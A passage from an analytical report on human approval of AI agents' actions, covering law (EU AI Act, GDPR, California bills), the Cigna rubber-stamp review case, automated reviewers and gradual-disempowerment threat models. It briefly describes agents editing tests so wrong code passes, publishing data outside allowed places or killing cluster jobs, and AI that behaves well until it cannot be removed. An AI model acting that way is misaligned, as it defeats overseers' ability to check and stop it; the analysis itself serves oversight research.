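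Managers are more likely to resist that pressure if they can see what they would lose. He and colleagues recommend that firms set targets for how much code people review and how closely, alongside targets for output, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent and clear rules about when to use it, because otherwise a firm can pay for review, receive a warning in time and still let the agent continue.

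## Which decisions keep a human approver

A decision is more likely to keep a human approver if the action is irreversible, it harms outsiders, no automatic test shows whether it was right, or the law requires a person to approve it. Outsiders here are people who are harmed but have no say in how the firm runs its agents, so an employee facing dismissal counts as one.

Irreversibility is a reason to check an action before it happens, but a human approver becomes useful when software can't do the check. A program can confirm that an invoice adds up, but whether a supplier is honest may depend on facts that aren't in any file, so somebody has to ask about them.

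Firms often pay for only part of the harm they cause to outsiders, so they won't always voluntarily keep a human approver for the decisions that most need one. The law can require an approver for these decisions, but it can't guarantee that the approver reviews them carefully.

### Five decisions

The table applies the properties to five decisions. A "yes" favours a human approver.

| Decision | Irreversible? | Harms outsiders? | No automatic test? | Law requires a person? |
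|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a test file | No | Rarely | Partly | No |
| Deploying to production | Partly | Yes | Partly | Rarely |
| Paying a new supplier | Usually | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |
| Dismissing an employee | Partly | Yes | Yes | In some places |
| Refusing medical cover | Sometimes | Yes | Mostly | In some places |

Editing a test file is the decision that least needs a human approver, because version control can restore the old file. But tests automatically check other code, so an agent that can't fix the online shop's delivery charge might change the test so that the wrong charge passes. To guard against this, whoever reviews the pull request can look at any changed tests, so the shop doesn't need to approve every edit.

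Deployment is harder to classify. A team can usually restore the previous version within minutes, but it can't undo a leak of customers' addresses. It can limit the damage by giving new code to 1% of customers first and watching for errors. As these methods improve, teams will probably stop requiring human approval for routine deployments. There is a stronger case for keeping it for changes to payments or to the structure of a database, because restoring the old code doesn't restore the money or the data.

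A payment to a fraudulent new supplier is usually hard to recover. Software can match the invoice to an order, but it has no earlier payments to compare it with, and a fraudster can send consistent paperwork. If 1 new supplier in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a 15-minute call to check costs $12 and catches 90% of frauds, the call pays for itself when the firm stands to lose more than about $13,000. The firm bears most of this loss, and a supplier can normally wait a day for its money, so competition gives the firm little reason to drop the call. The firm should apply the limit to the supplier's total, since several small payments could otherwise each fall below it.

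An employer can reverse a dismissal, but the employee may already have lost months of pay or moved away. No test can settle whether the dismissal was fair. Review is also cheap because dismissals are rare. A firm that dismisses 20 of its 1,000 employees a year and reviews each case for two hours would spend 40 hours, or about $1,900 at the earlier rate of $48 an hour. No rival could gain much by skipping that review. A delivery platform that manages hundreds of thousands of drivers would save far more.

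Refusing medical cover before treatment can harm a patient's health. If the insurer refuses after treatment, the patient gets a bill that the insurer can later repay. Software can detect a missing form, but deciding whether a patient needs a treatment takes clinical judgement. Careful review is expensive because insurers make so many of these decisions, and an insurer that pays claims from its own funds saves money when it wrongly refuses one. Unless the law requires a careful approver, a firm has less reason to keep one for this decision than for any other in the table.

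### What agent makers reserve for people

Makers of coding agents use some of the same properties to decide which actions their automated reviewers should block. Anthropic's auto mode targets actions that are "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment". In one internal case, an agent that failed to upload a report to a company drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. In another, it stopped an agent that was about to shut down processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster. The agent had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

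Administrators can add rules to the actions that auto mode should never approve, such as sending secrets outside. These rules apply even when an employee asks for the action. The online shop could use such a rule to stop agents from making a first payment to any supplier. The rule wouldn't create an approval checkpoint, because it would block the agent instead of having it wait for an answer. An employee would have to make the payment personally or leave auto mode.

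Users can approve other actions, such as a deployment, long before they happen. A developer who writes "fix the bug and deploy it" has approved code that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes production changes themselves, but a firm under pressure can ignore this advice.

The equivalent list for Codex, in the May 2026 version of OpenAI's documentation, has four main kinds of action that Auto-review should block: sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords or other credentials, broad or lasting reductions in security, and destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. A user can approve a blocked action for one retry. The retry goes back to the automated reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. Somebody would then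 have to change the policy or do the work outside Codex for the action to go ahead.

OpenAI reserves one kind of request for people. When Codex operates desktop apps by clicking and typing, the user decides which apps it may use, even with Auto-review on. That approval covers access to an app, not each action within it. If the app is the shop's banking software, permission to open it gives little indication of which payments the user wants.

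Neither company's list includes decisions about dismissals or medical coverage. Both companies designed these reviewers mainly for work on computers, where an agent's worst mistakes are deleting or leaking data. A firm that uses agents to make decisions about people has to require human approval for those decisions itself, unless a law already requires it.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

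An employer could meet these duties with a trained manager who monitors a system and can step in, even if the manager doesn't approve every output. The Act comes closest to requiring an approval checkpoint in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it. Some police, migration and border uses are exempt.

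The high-risk list includes systems that help decide whether to dismiss an employee, those that assess eligibility for public healthcare, and those that assess risks and set prices for health insurance. It doesn't clearly cover a private insurer's decision on a single claim. A coding agent that edits a shop's tests or deploys its website would normally fall outside the list, as would an agent that pays suppliers.

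These duties don't apply yet. The main ones were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. The stated reasons for the delay include late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected.

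A system already in use when the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly. An employer that starts using a dismissal tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years, while a rival that buys a new one a month later could not. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Dismissing an employee clearly qualifies, and refusing someone medical cover normally would too. Editing a test file or deploying code would not, because neither is a decision about an individual.

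A firm may automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. These rights let the person have the decision reviewed afterwards, but they don't guarantee that a human approves it first. If the decision uses health data, which an insurer would usually need to judge a claim, the firm must also have explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest.

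A nominal approver shouldn't be enough to avoid Article 22. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a dismissal might still count as an automated decision if the manager who approves it almost always follows an agent's recommendation.

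Article 22 could change under GDPR amendments that the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, which the European Parliament tracks in *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. These amendments are separate from the AI omnibus of July 2026, which doesn't amend the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a more permissive rule. One change would let firms rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision instead. The proposal was still pending in May 2026. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft among the member states had dropped the change to Article 22. The original text applies until legislators adopt an amendment.

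### California's rules on dismissal and medical care

California's Senate Bill 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, sets a more specific duty for employers from 1 July 2027. Under the bill's text (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision, using the data behind the system's output or other evidence such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision.

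Human approval requires more than a signature, but the approver does not have to consult independent evidence. Suppose a system recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because her scanner data show that she packs too slowly. If the scanner is faulty, a manager who checks the same data will see the same low packing rate, but talking to the worker's supervisor might reveal the fault.

The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output. In a dispute, if it is shown that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or didn't rely primarily on the system. The employer may therefore have to explain what the reviewer did, which makes it harder to rely on a signature alone.

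The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes two hours and a token one takes a minute, the token review saves about $95 at $48 an hour. The penalty alone therefore deters token reviews only if the chance of being penalised is above 19%. Civil cases can also bring punitive damages and legal fees, which would lower that threshold. However, lawmakers removed a provision that would have let workers sue for violations themselves, leaving enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

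The law is also narrower than a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that the earlier bill covered independent contractors and most employment decisions, including hiring and promotion. The new law therefore doesn't protect delivery drivers who work as contractors, although they often work for platforms large enough to gain from automating dismissals. A union can waive the law in a collective agreement that meets certain conditions.

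Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide this. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances.

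The law doesn't stop software from approving care. An insurer can accept most requests immediately and send a clinician only those it might refuse, so it pays for human review only on decisions that could harm patients. Automatic approval is safer here than with a coding agent, because wrongly approving care mainly costs the insurer money.

PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that Assembly Bill 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement about treatment.

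### Approval in 1.2 seconds

A dispute over the American health insurer Cigna illustrates how little a required approval can involve. Cigna used a program called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which compared each treatment with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted for it. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor to refuse. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica that the doctors signed off refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

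At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take one doctor 100 hours, or two and a half weeks. If doctors spent five minutes on each, the work would take 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for two months. At an assumed $150 an hour, the cost of reviewing each claim would rise from 5 cents to $12.50.

Careful review could cost the insurer even more than that. Suppose the average claim is worth $300 and a careful doctor would find that 5% of the refusals were wrong. For each claim reviewed, the insurer would spend $12.50 on the doctor and pay out another $15 on average. Catching an error saved the firm money under the earlier break-even rule, but here it costs the insurer money unless patients appeal or a court makes it pay for wrongful refusals.

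Cigna disputes this account. It has said that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care, and in its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The program is much simpler than an AI agent, but the case is relevant to human approval because of the doctor's role. A more capable system could produce recommendations that are even easier to sign without reading.

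Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for benefits under the federal law on employee benefit plans, along with three plaintiffs' claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he let other fiduciary duty and unfair competition claims proceed, given Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

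That ruling decided only which claims could continue. No court in the case has yet decided whether a signature after 1.2 seconds counts as a doctor's review. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026. The parties asked for a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share documents and witnesses.

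A trial on that date would begin about five years after the refusals that ProPublica reported. An insurer saves money on fast approvals from the first day, while any liability comes years later and is uncertain.

### Whether a legal duty helps

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when organisations follow them. He examined 41 such policies. Some prohibit decisions made solely by software, some tell officials to use discretion, and others require meaningful human input. His review of the research suggests that people usually can't provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad recommendations, override good ones, and often can't tell the two apart.

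Green also objects that the policies legitimise flawed systems. Suppose an insurer's software wrongly refuses treatment to one patient in five. Regulators might hesitate to let it act alone. Once a doctor has to sign each refusal, the system appears safe, although the doctor may sign nearly all of them. The insurer can then blame the doctor for mistakes, and nobody asks whether the insurer should have used the software at all.

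Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision, and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Private firms have no equivalent duty to hold a public review, but a regulator could still require an insurer to test whether its doctors catch wrong refusals before allowing it to rely on their review.

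*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) found that the draft AI Act put little emphasis on what overseers were responsible for. The final Act partly addresses this by requiring competent overseers with adequate support, but it doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch.

Supporters of legal duties can reply that Green's argument leaves out competition. In the original two-shop game, a law requiring both shops to keep their approvers would raise each shop's profit from 8 to 10, and neither could win customers by dropping its approver.

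The reply holds only if the duty applies to every serious rival. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 partly over compliance costs, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Employers in California face the same duty, but a competitor whose staff are in another state may not. The AI Act's exemption for older systems creates a similar difference between firms in the same market.

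The loophole is even larger if the law accepts any signature. Suppose each shop must have an engineer approve every deployment, but a one-second click is enough. A shop that just clicks is nearly as fast as one with no approver, and catches almost nothing. The law has removed the advantage of dropping the approver, but shops still gain by rushing approvals. The payoffs are therefore close to those of the original game, and both shops end up clicking.

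A rule that requires a result is harder to satisfy with cursory review. The SEC's rule for brokers specified which kinds of orders their checks had to stop. For human approvers, a regulator could plant known errors among the cases and set a minimum catch rate. An insurer whose doctors missed nearly all the planted errors would have to give them more time, hire more doctors or send them fewer claims. Its rivals would have to meet the same standard.

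## Whether fewer approvals add up to a loss of human control

Laws and costs may preserve human approval for payments, dismissals and a few other decisions while agents do most other work without it. Even then, the online shop's managers may remain in control of it, because they can still decide what to sell, how much to spend and whether to use agents at all. But some researchers see lost approvals as part of a larger process in which many small decisions to delegate leave people with little influence over companies, markets and governments.

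### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose this influence even if no AI system tried to take it. They first observe that economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees this.

People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because the institutions need them. Payments for labour make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumers, who mostly live on those payments, account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have a reason to educate people and grant them rights. Kulveit and colleagues consider this second kind of influence more important, and say it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

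If AI replaces human work and judgement, people lose influence. A strike achieves little when the employer can use AI instead, and people without wages have less to spend. The paper compares this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and can therefore be less attentive to their citizens.

Institutions also reward some results that harm people, and AI could pursue those results more effectively. An agent told to raise the online shop's sales might become very good at selling people things they later regret buying. The damage can spread from one institution to another. For example, companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying for weaker rules, which lets them automate more. In the mild outcome, people stay prosperous but no longer decide where society is going. In the extreme outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and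 energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs.

Competition drives much of this process. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give AI substantial control, possibly until they can no longer compete. Their paper includes no data on firms that dropped approvals, and the two-shop game suggests the claim holds only where a firm loses enough sales from a short delay.

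Approvals also have a limited role in this argument, because people are protected mainly by institutions' need for their work, and approvals are only a small part of that work. The online shop would need very few people if one engineer approved every deployment and agents did everything else. It could also drop every approval and still depend on dozens of engineers to decide what to build.

### Dependence that feeds itself

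*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a firm might become unable to reverse its decision to delegate to AI. Once AI sets the pace of business, people need more AI to keep up. They hand over larger decisions, lose the skills to make those decisions themselves, and find that switching the systems off would cut off their income. The paper compares the systems to a power grid, which a country can't shut down without immense harm. It presents this as a forecast and does not measure any of the steps.

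An earlier account, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, puts more weight on what people can measure. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argues that AI will make it much easier to achieve goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than ones that are hard to measure, such as less crime. He expects people to correct the measures for a while, until the system becomes too complex for them to do so. A similar problem already affects decisions about approvals, because a firm can easily measure how long approvals take but rarely learns which mistakes an attentive approver would have stopped.

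Christiano also describes a more violent outcome, in which some AI systems seek influence for themselves. These systems behave well while people can still remove them, and stop once people could not recover from a widespread failure. He adds a version without open conflict, in which military leaders give an order one day and find that their automated forces ignore it. For both outcomes, Christiano assumes that researchers have failed to build AI that tries to do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if each system followed its instructions.

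In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. He said that once that had happened, almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AI systems, would oppose undoing it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by Bengio and colleagues, offers evidence closer to current products. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, cite it as describing agents that carry out longer sequences of actions with less oversight but remain unreliable on complex tasks. They also cite its warning of an evaluation gap, meaning that tests before release can poorly predict how a system will behave in use. A firm that requires human approval for fewer actions relies more on those tests. But agents that run longer without supervision are still far from being impossible to stop.

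### From one checkpoint to lost control

Together, these accounts suggest a chain of events leading from a removed checkpoint to lost control. The table applies this chain to the online shop.

| Link | What happens at the shop | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals go | Agents deploy code without waiting for an engineer | Evidence, mainly from coding agents |
| Reviewers lose time and skill | Engineers have more code to check and write less of it themselves | Evidence on time, weaker evidence on skill |
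| Work adapts to machine speed | Other agents change prices and order stock within seconds of each deployment | A few cases and an analogy |
| Restoring approval costs too much | Waiting for a person would hold up the whole shop | Calculation and analogy |
| Formal authority has no effect | Managers order a stop, but nobody can carry it out | Conjecture |

There is good evidence that human approvals are being removed. Many users have switched them off, and Anthropic has replaced them by default with an automated reviewer. Competition is one possible reason, but approval fatigue and convenience explain much of the change at least as well.

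Reviewers also have less time for each review. At the software company that doubled its output, each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The loss of skill that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi expect is harder to establish. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that skills could decline even before agents take over the work, because people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear. If the shop hires no junior engineers for five years, it may run short of senior ones who understand its payment system. A firm can hire more reviewers to restore review time, but only while there are skilled people to hire.

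Some work has already adapted to machine speed. Stock traders built a business on trading within fractions of a second, and the OpenAI team whose agents wrote all its code preferred fixing mistakes to waiting. But most production agents in the earlier survey could take minutes to respond, which leaves time for a person to answer an approval request.

The cost of restoring approval depends on which approvals a firm wants back. At the rates used earlier, an agent sends about 11 requests an hour to leave its sandbox. If each takes one minute to answer, a firm with 5 agents needs just under one full-time approver. If the firm drops approvals and then grows to 500 agents, restoring them all would take about 92 people and cost $4,400 an hour, at $48 an hour each. If only 1 request in 100 is for something like a risky deployment or a payment to a new supplier, reviewing just those, at five minutes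 each, would take about five people and cost around $220 an hour.

This step is weak because a shop can grow until it can't afford to restore every approval but can still restore the important ones fairly cheaply. The calculation assumes that the shop can identify the important requests and find people able to judge them. It also leaves out losses from making other agents wait, which could be much larger if their work depends on an immediate answer.

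The last step in the argument, from fewer approvals to a loss of human control, has the least support. Cigna's doctors had the authority to overturn a refusal but reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each, so reviewers can keep signing off on decisions while having little effect on them. However, Cigna's executives could have given the doctors more time whenever they liked, so they still had plenty of control even if the doctors had little.

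The British monarchy is a closer analogy, because the government still acts in the king's name although he no longer decides what it does. But Parliament took much of the monarchy's power through civil war and revolution, rather than gradually and unnoticed, and that power went to other people.

A chain of uncertain steps is less likely to happen in full than any one of its steps. If the first of five steps had an 80% chance of happening, and each later step had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five would be about 33%. That isn't the total risk of losing control, since people could lose it in other ways. But strong evidence for the first step is only weak evidence for the last, a point Sienicki and Sienicki make about arguments for AI catastrophe in general.

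### Would people still own the machines?

Some critics accept that AI may replace most human work but doubt that people would lose power as a result. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, calls the economic part of the argument "unconvincing as stated". It argues that people who no longer earn wages could still own capital, have AI systems invest it for them, and receive government payments funded by taxes on AI. It describes power-seeking AI systems and AI-assisted coups as more plausible dangers.

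The essay takes one version of gradual disempowerment more seriously. In that version, AI systems don't seek power but serve people's interests imperfectly, and the errors add up as people hand over more decisions. The essay treats this as a possibility worth considering, not an established risk.

Kulveit answers such objections in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). He agrees that states can regulate economies, that culture can influence states and that economic power can shape culture. But he argues that people who study one of these systems tend to rely on another to keep humans in charge, although all three would need humans less at the same time. For example, people living on state payments would depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

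Owning capital may not solve this. A worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on investments would have no income left if they were stolen. The value of those investments also depends on the state's willingness to protect them. Critics can reply that states already protect property, and that owners with capable AI advisers would see a threat coming and resist it.

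Much of this disagreement depends on whom the AI systems obey. If everyone has an AI adviser that faithfully serves their interests, people should be able to notice that they are losing influence and organise against it. But if the most capable systems serve companies and government agencies, those systems could follow instructions perfectly and still leave most people with less say. The two sides partly agree, since Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates that would represent individuals. Neither side has data that could settle the disagreement, because no economy has come close to running without human labour.

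The critics' argument suggests a different danger, that removing approvals leaves people in control but fewer of them. An engineer who must approve a deployment can refuse to release something illegal, even if the managers want it. If the company removes that engineer and its agents obey the managers, it loses that check. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about states, where officials and soldiers can refuse an order that an obedient machine would carry out.

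### What people could keep

People may lose little control by no longer approving single actions if they still control goals, budgets and shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki say that control doesn't require a person to approve every action, provided that limited permissions, automated monitoring and tested ways of stopping the agents work. A company director similarly controls staff without reading their emails. This approach also fits how people already use Claude Code, mostly deciding what to do and leaving the agent to decide how.

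These controls protect against different failures. A budget of $1,000 a day limits how much money an agent can lose, even if nobody understands what it is doing, but doesn't prevent it from leaking customers' addresses. Control over goals helps only if people can tell whether the agent is meeting them, and Christiano expects people to lose that ability.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish shutting down one component from shutting down the process it belongs to. If the shop turns off a pricing agent that has made a mistake, another agent may already have ordered stock based on the wrong prices. Managers may also hesitate to stop an agent that the shop can't trade without, even though they have the right to.

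Better automated checks could strengthen oversight by leaving people more time for large decisions, but that depends on what the firm does with the saved time. The online shop's engineers could use the hours saved on routine approvals to question the agents' plans. The shop could also cut their jobs or have them run more agents, and it has a reason to do so if its rivals are cutting costs.

Christiano argues that if AI systems become better at reasoning than people, only other AI systems will be able to check them, and those could develop the same faults. This is conjecture about future models, and the mistakes Anthropic found in its current automated reviewer were more ordinary.

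Firms have also brought human review back. Amazon tightened it for its most important shopping systems after costly outages, which suggests that dropping a check is not always irreversible. But Amazon noticed the failures within hours, lost money directly and still had engineers who could do the reviews. A firm whose agents cause slow or hidden damage may get no such warning. Christiano worries that society might fix small failures so well that it never has one serious enough to make people act before it is too late.

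### Can people take authority back?

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish heavy delegation from lost control. Under their definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and have no realistic way to regain it. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control is enough. People must be able to reverse the delegation in practice, not just have the legal right to.

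The definition concerns humanity as a whole, but the same question applies to a firm. Suppose one shop lets agents deploy without approval but checks every month that its engineers can take over. Another has an engineer approve every deployment, but nobody there could repair the payment system or keep the shop open if the agents stopped. The first shop has a better chance of regaining control, even though it requires fewer approvals.

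According to Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis of why an off switch may not be enough, people who want to stop a harmful process need to notice it, find its source, have the authority to act and be able to cut off the right parts. They also need another way to keep essential services running. A restored approval will be a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, enough time and the power to change the outcome.

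This framework is conceptual and sets no threshold for any of these conditions. The fact that nobody has reversed a loss yet also doesn't prove that it is permanent, because a company that hasn't restored approvals in three years may be unable to or may see no reason to.

Competition complicates the test because a firm may be technically able to restore approvals but unable to afford to do so alone. In the original two-shop game, a shop that restores approvals alone loses profit. Managers at either shop could truthfully say they can't realistically restore approvals, even though a law covering both shops would make them better off.

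The test should therefore cover whole industries as well as single firms. The SEC's rule for stockbrokers passed it, because regulators restored a check that no broker could easily have restored alone. Kulveit and colleagues support rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them. Countries that adopt such rules alone may also fall behind those that don't.

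### Signs to watch

The most direct sign of lost control would be that bringing approvals back took more money and time than before. A firm can measure both with a drill. The online shop could require human approval of all risky deployments for one week each quarter, then record how long it took to find qualified approvers, how much work piled up and how many planted errors the approvers caught. If the shop doubles in size and the drill costs twice as much, the shop has not become more dependent on its agents relative to its size, but it probably has if the drill costs ten times as much.

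The share of plans that users reject is another sign of human control, because people can still change what an agent sets out to do when they review its plan. Claude Code users reportedly reject 39% of plans. If that share fell sharply, users might be paying less attention, but the plans might also have improved. Suppose 40% of plans are flawed, and users reject 90% of the flawed plans and none of the others, for an overall rejection rate of 36%. That rate would fall to 9% if only 10% of plans were flawed and users stayed just as careful, or if 40% were still flawed but users rejected only 22.5% of them. A firm can tell these cases apart by planting some flawed plans and counting how many its staff reject.

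Staff also need to be able to do the work without AI, at least well enough to keep essential services running. To test this, the shop could ask its engineers to find and repair a fault in a copy of the payment system with the agents switched off, and compare their time with earlier attempts. Slower typing or a forgotten command would matter little, but if nobody could explain how a refund reaches the customer, nobody could judge an agent's repair either.

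The exercise should cover the automated reviewer too. If the reviewer runs on the same company's models as the agents, it is not an independent backup, because one fault or outage could disable both.

For the wider economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, how much money AI spends without supervision, and AI's share of GDP. A rise in these would show that people are delegating more. Researchers would need to combine the figures with results from drills like the shop's to find out whether people could still reverse that delegation, but firms have little reason to publish a drill that went badly.
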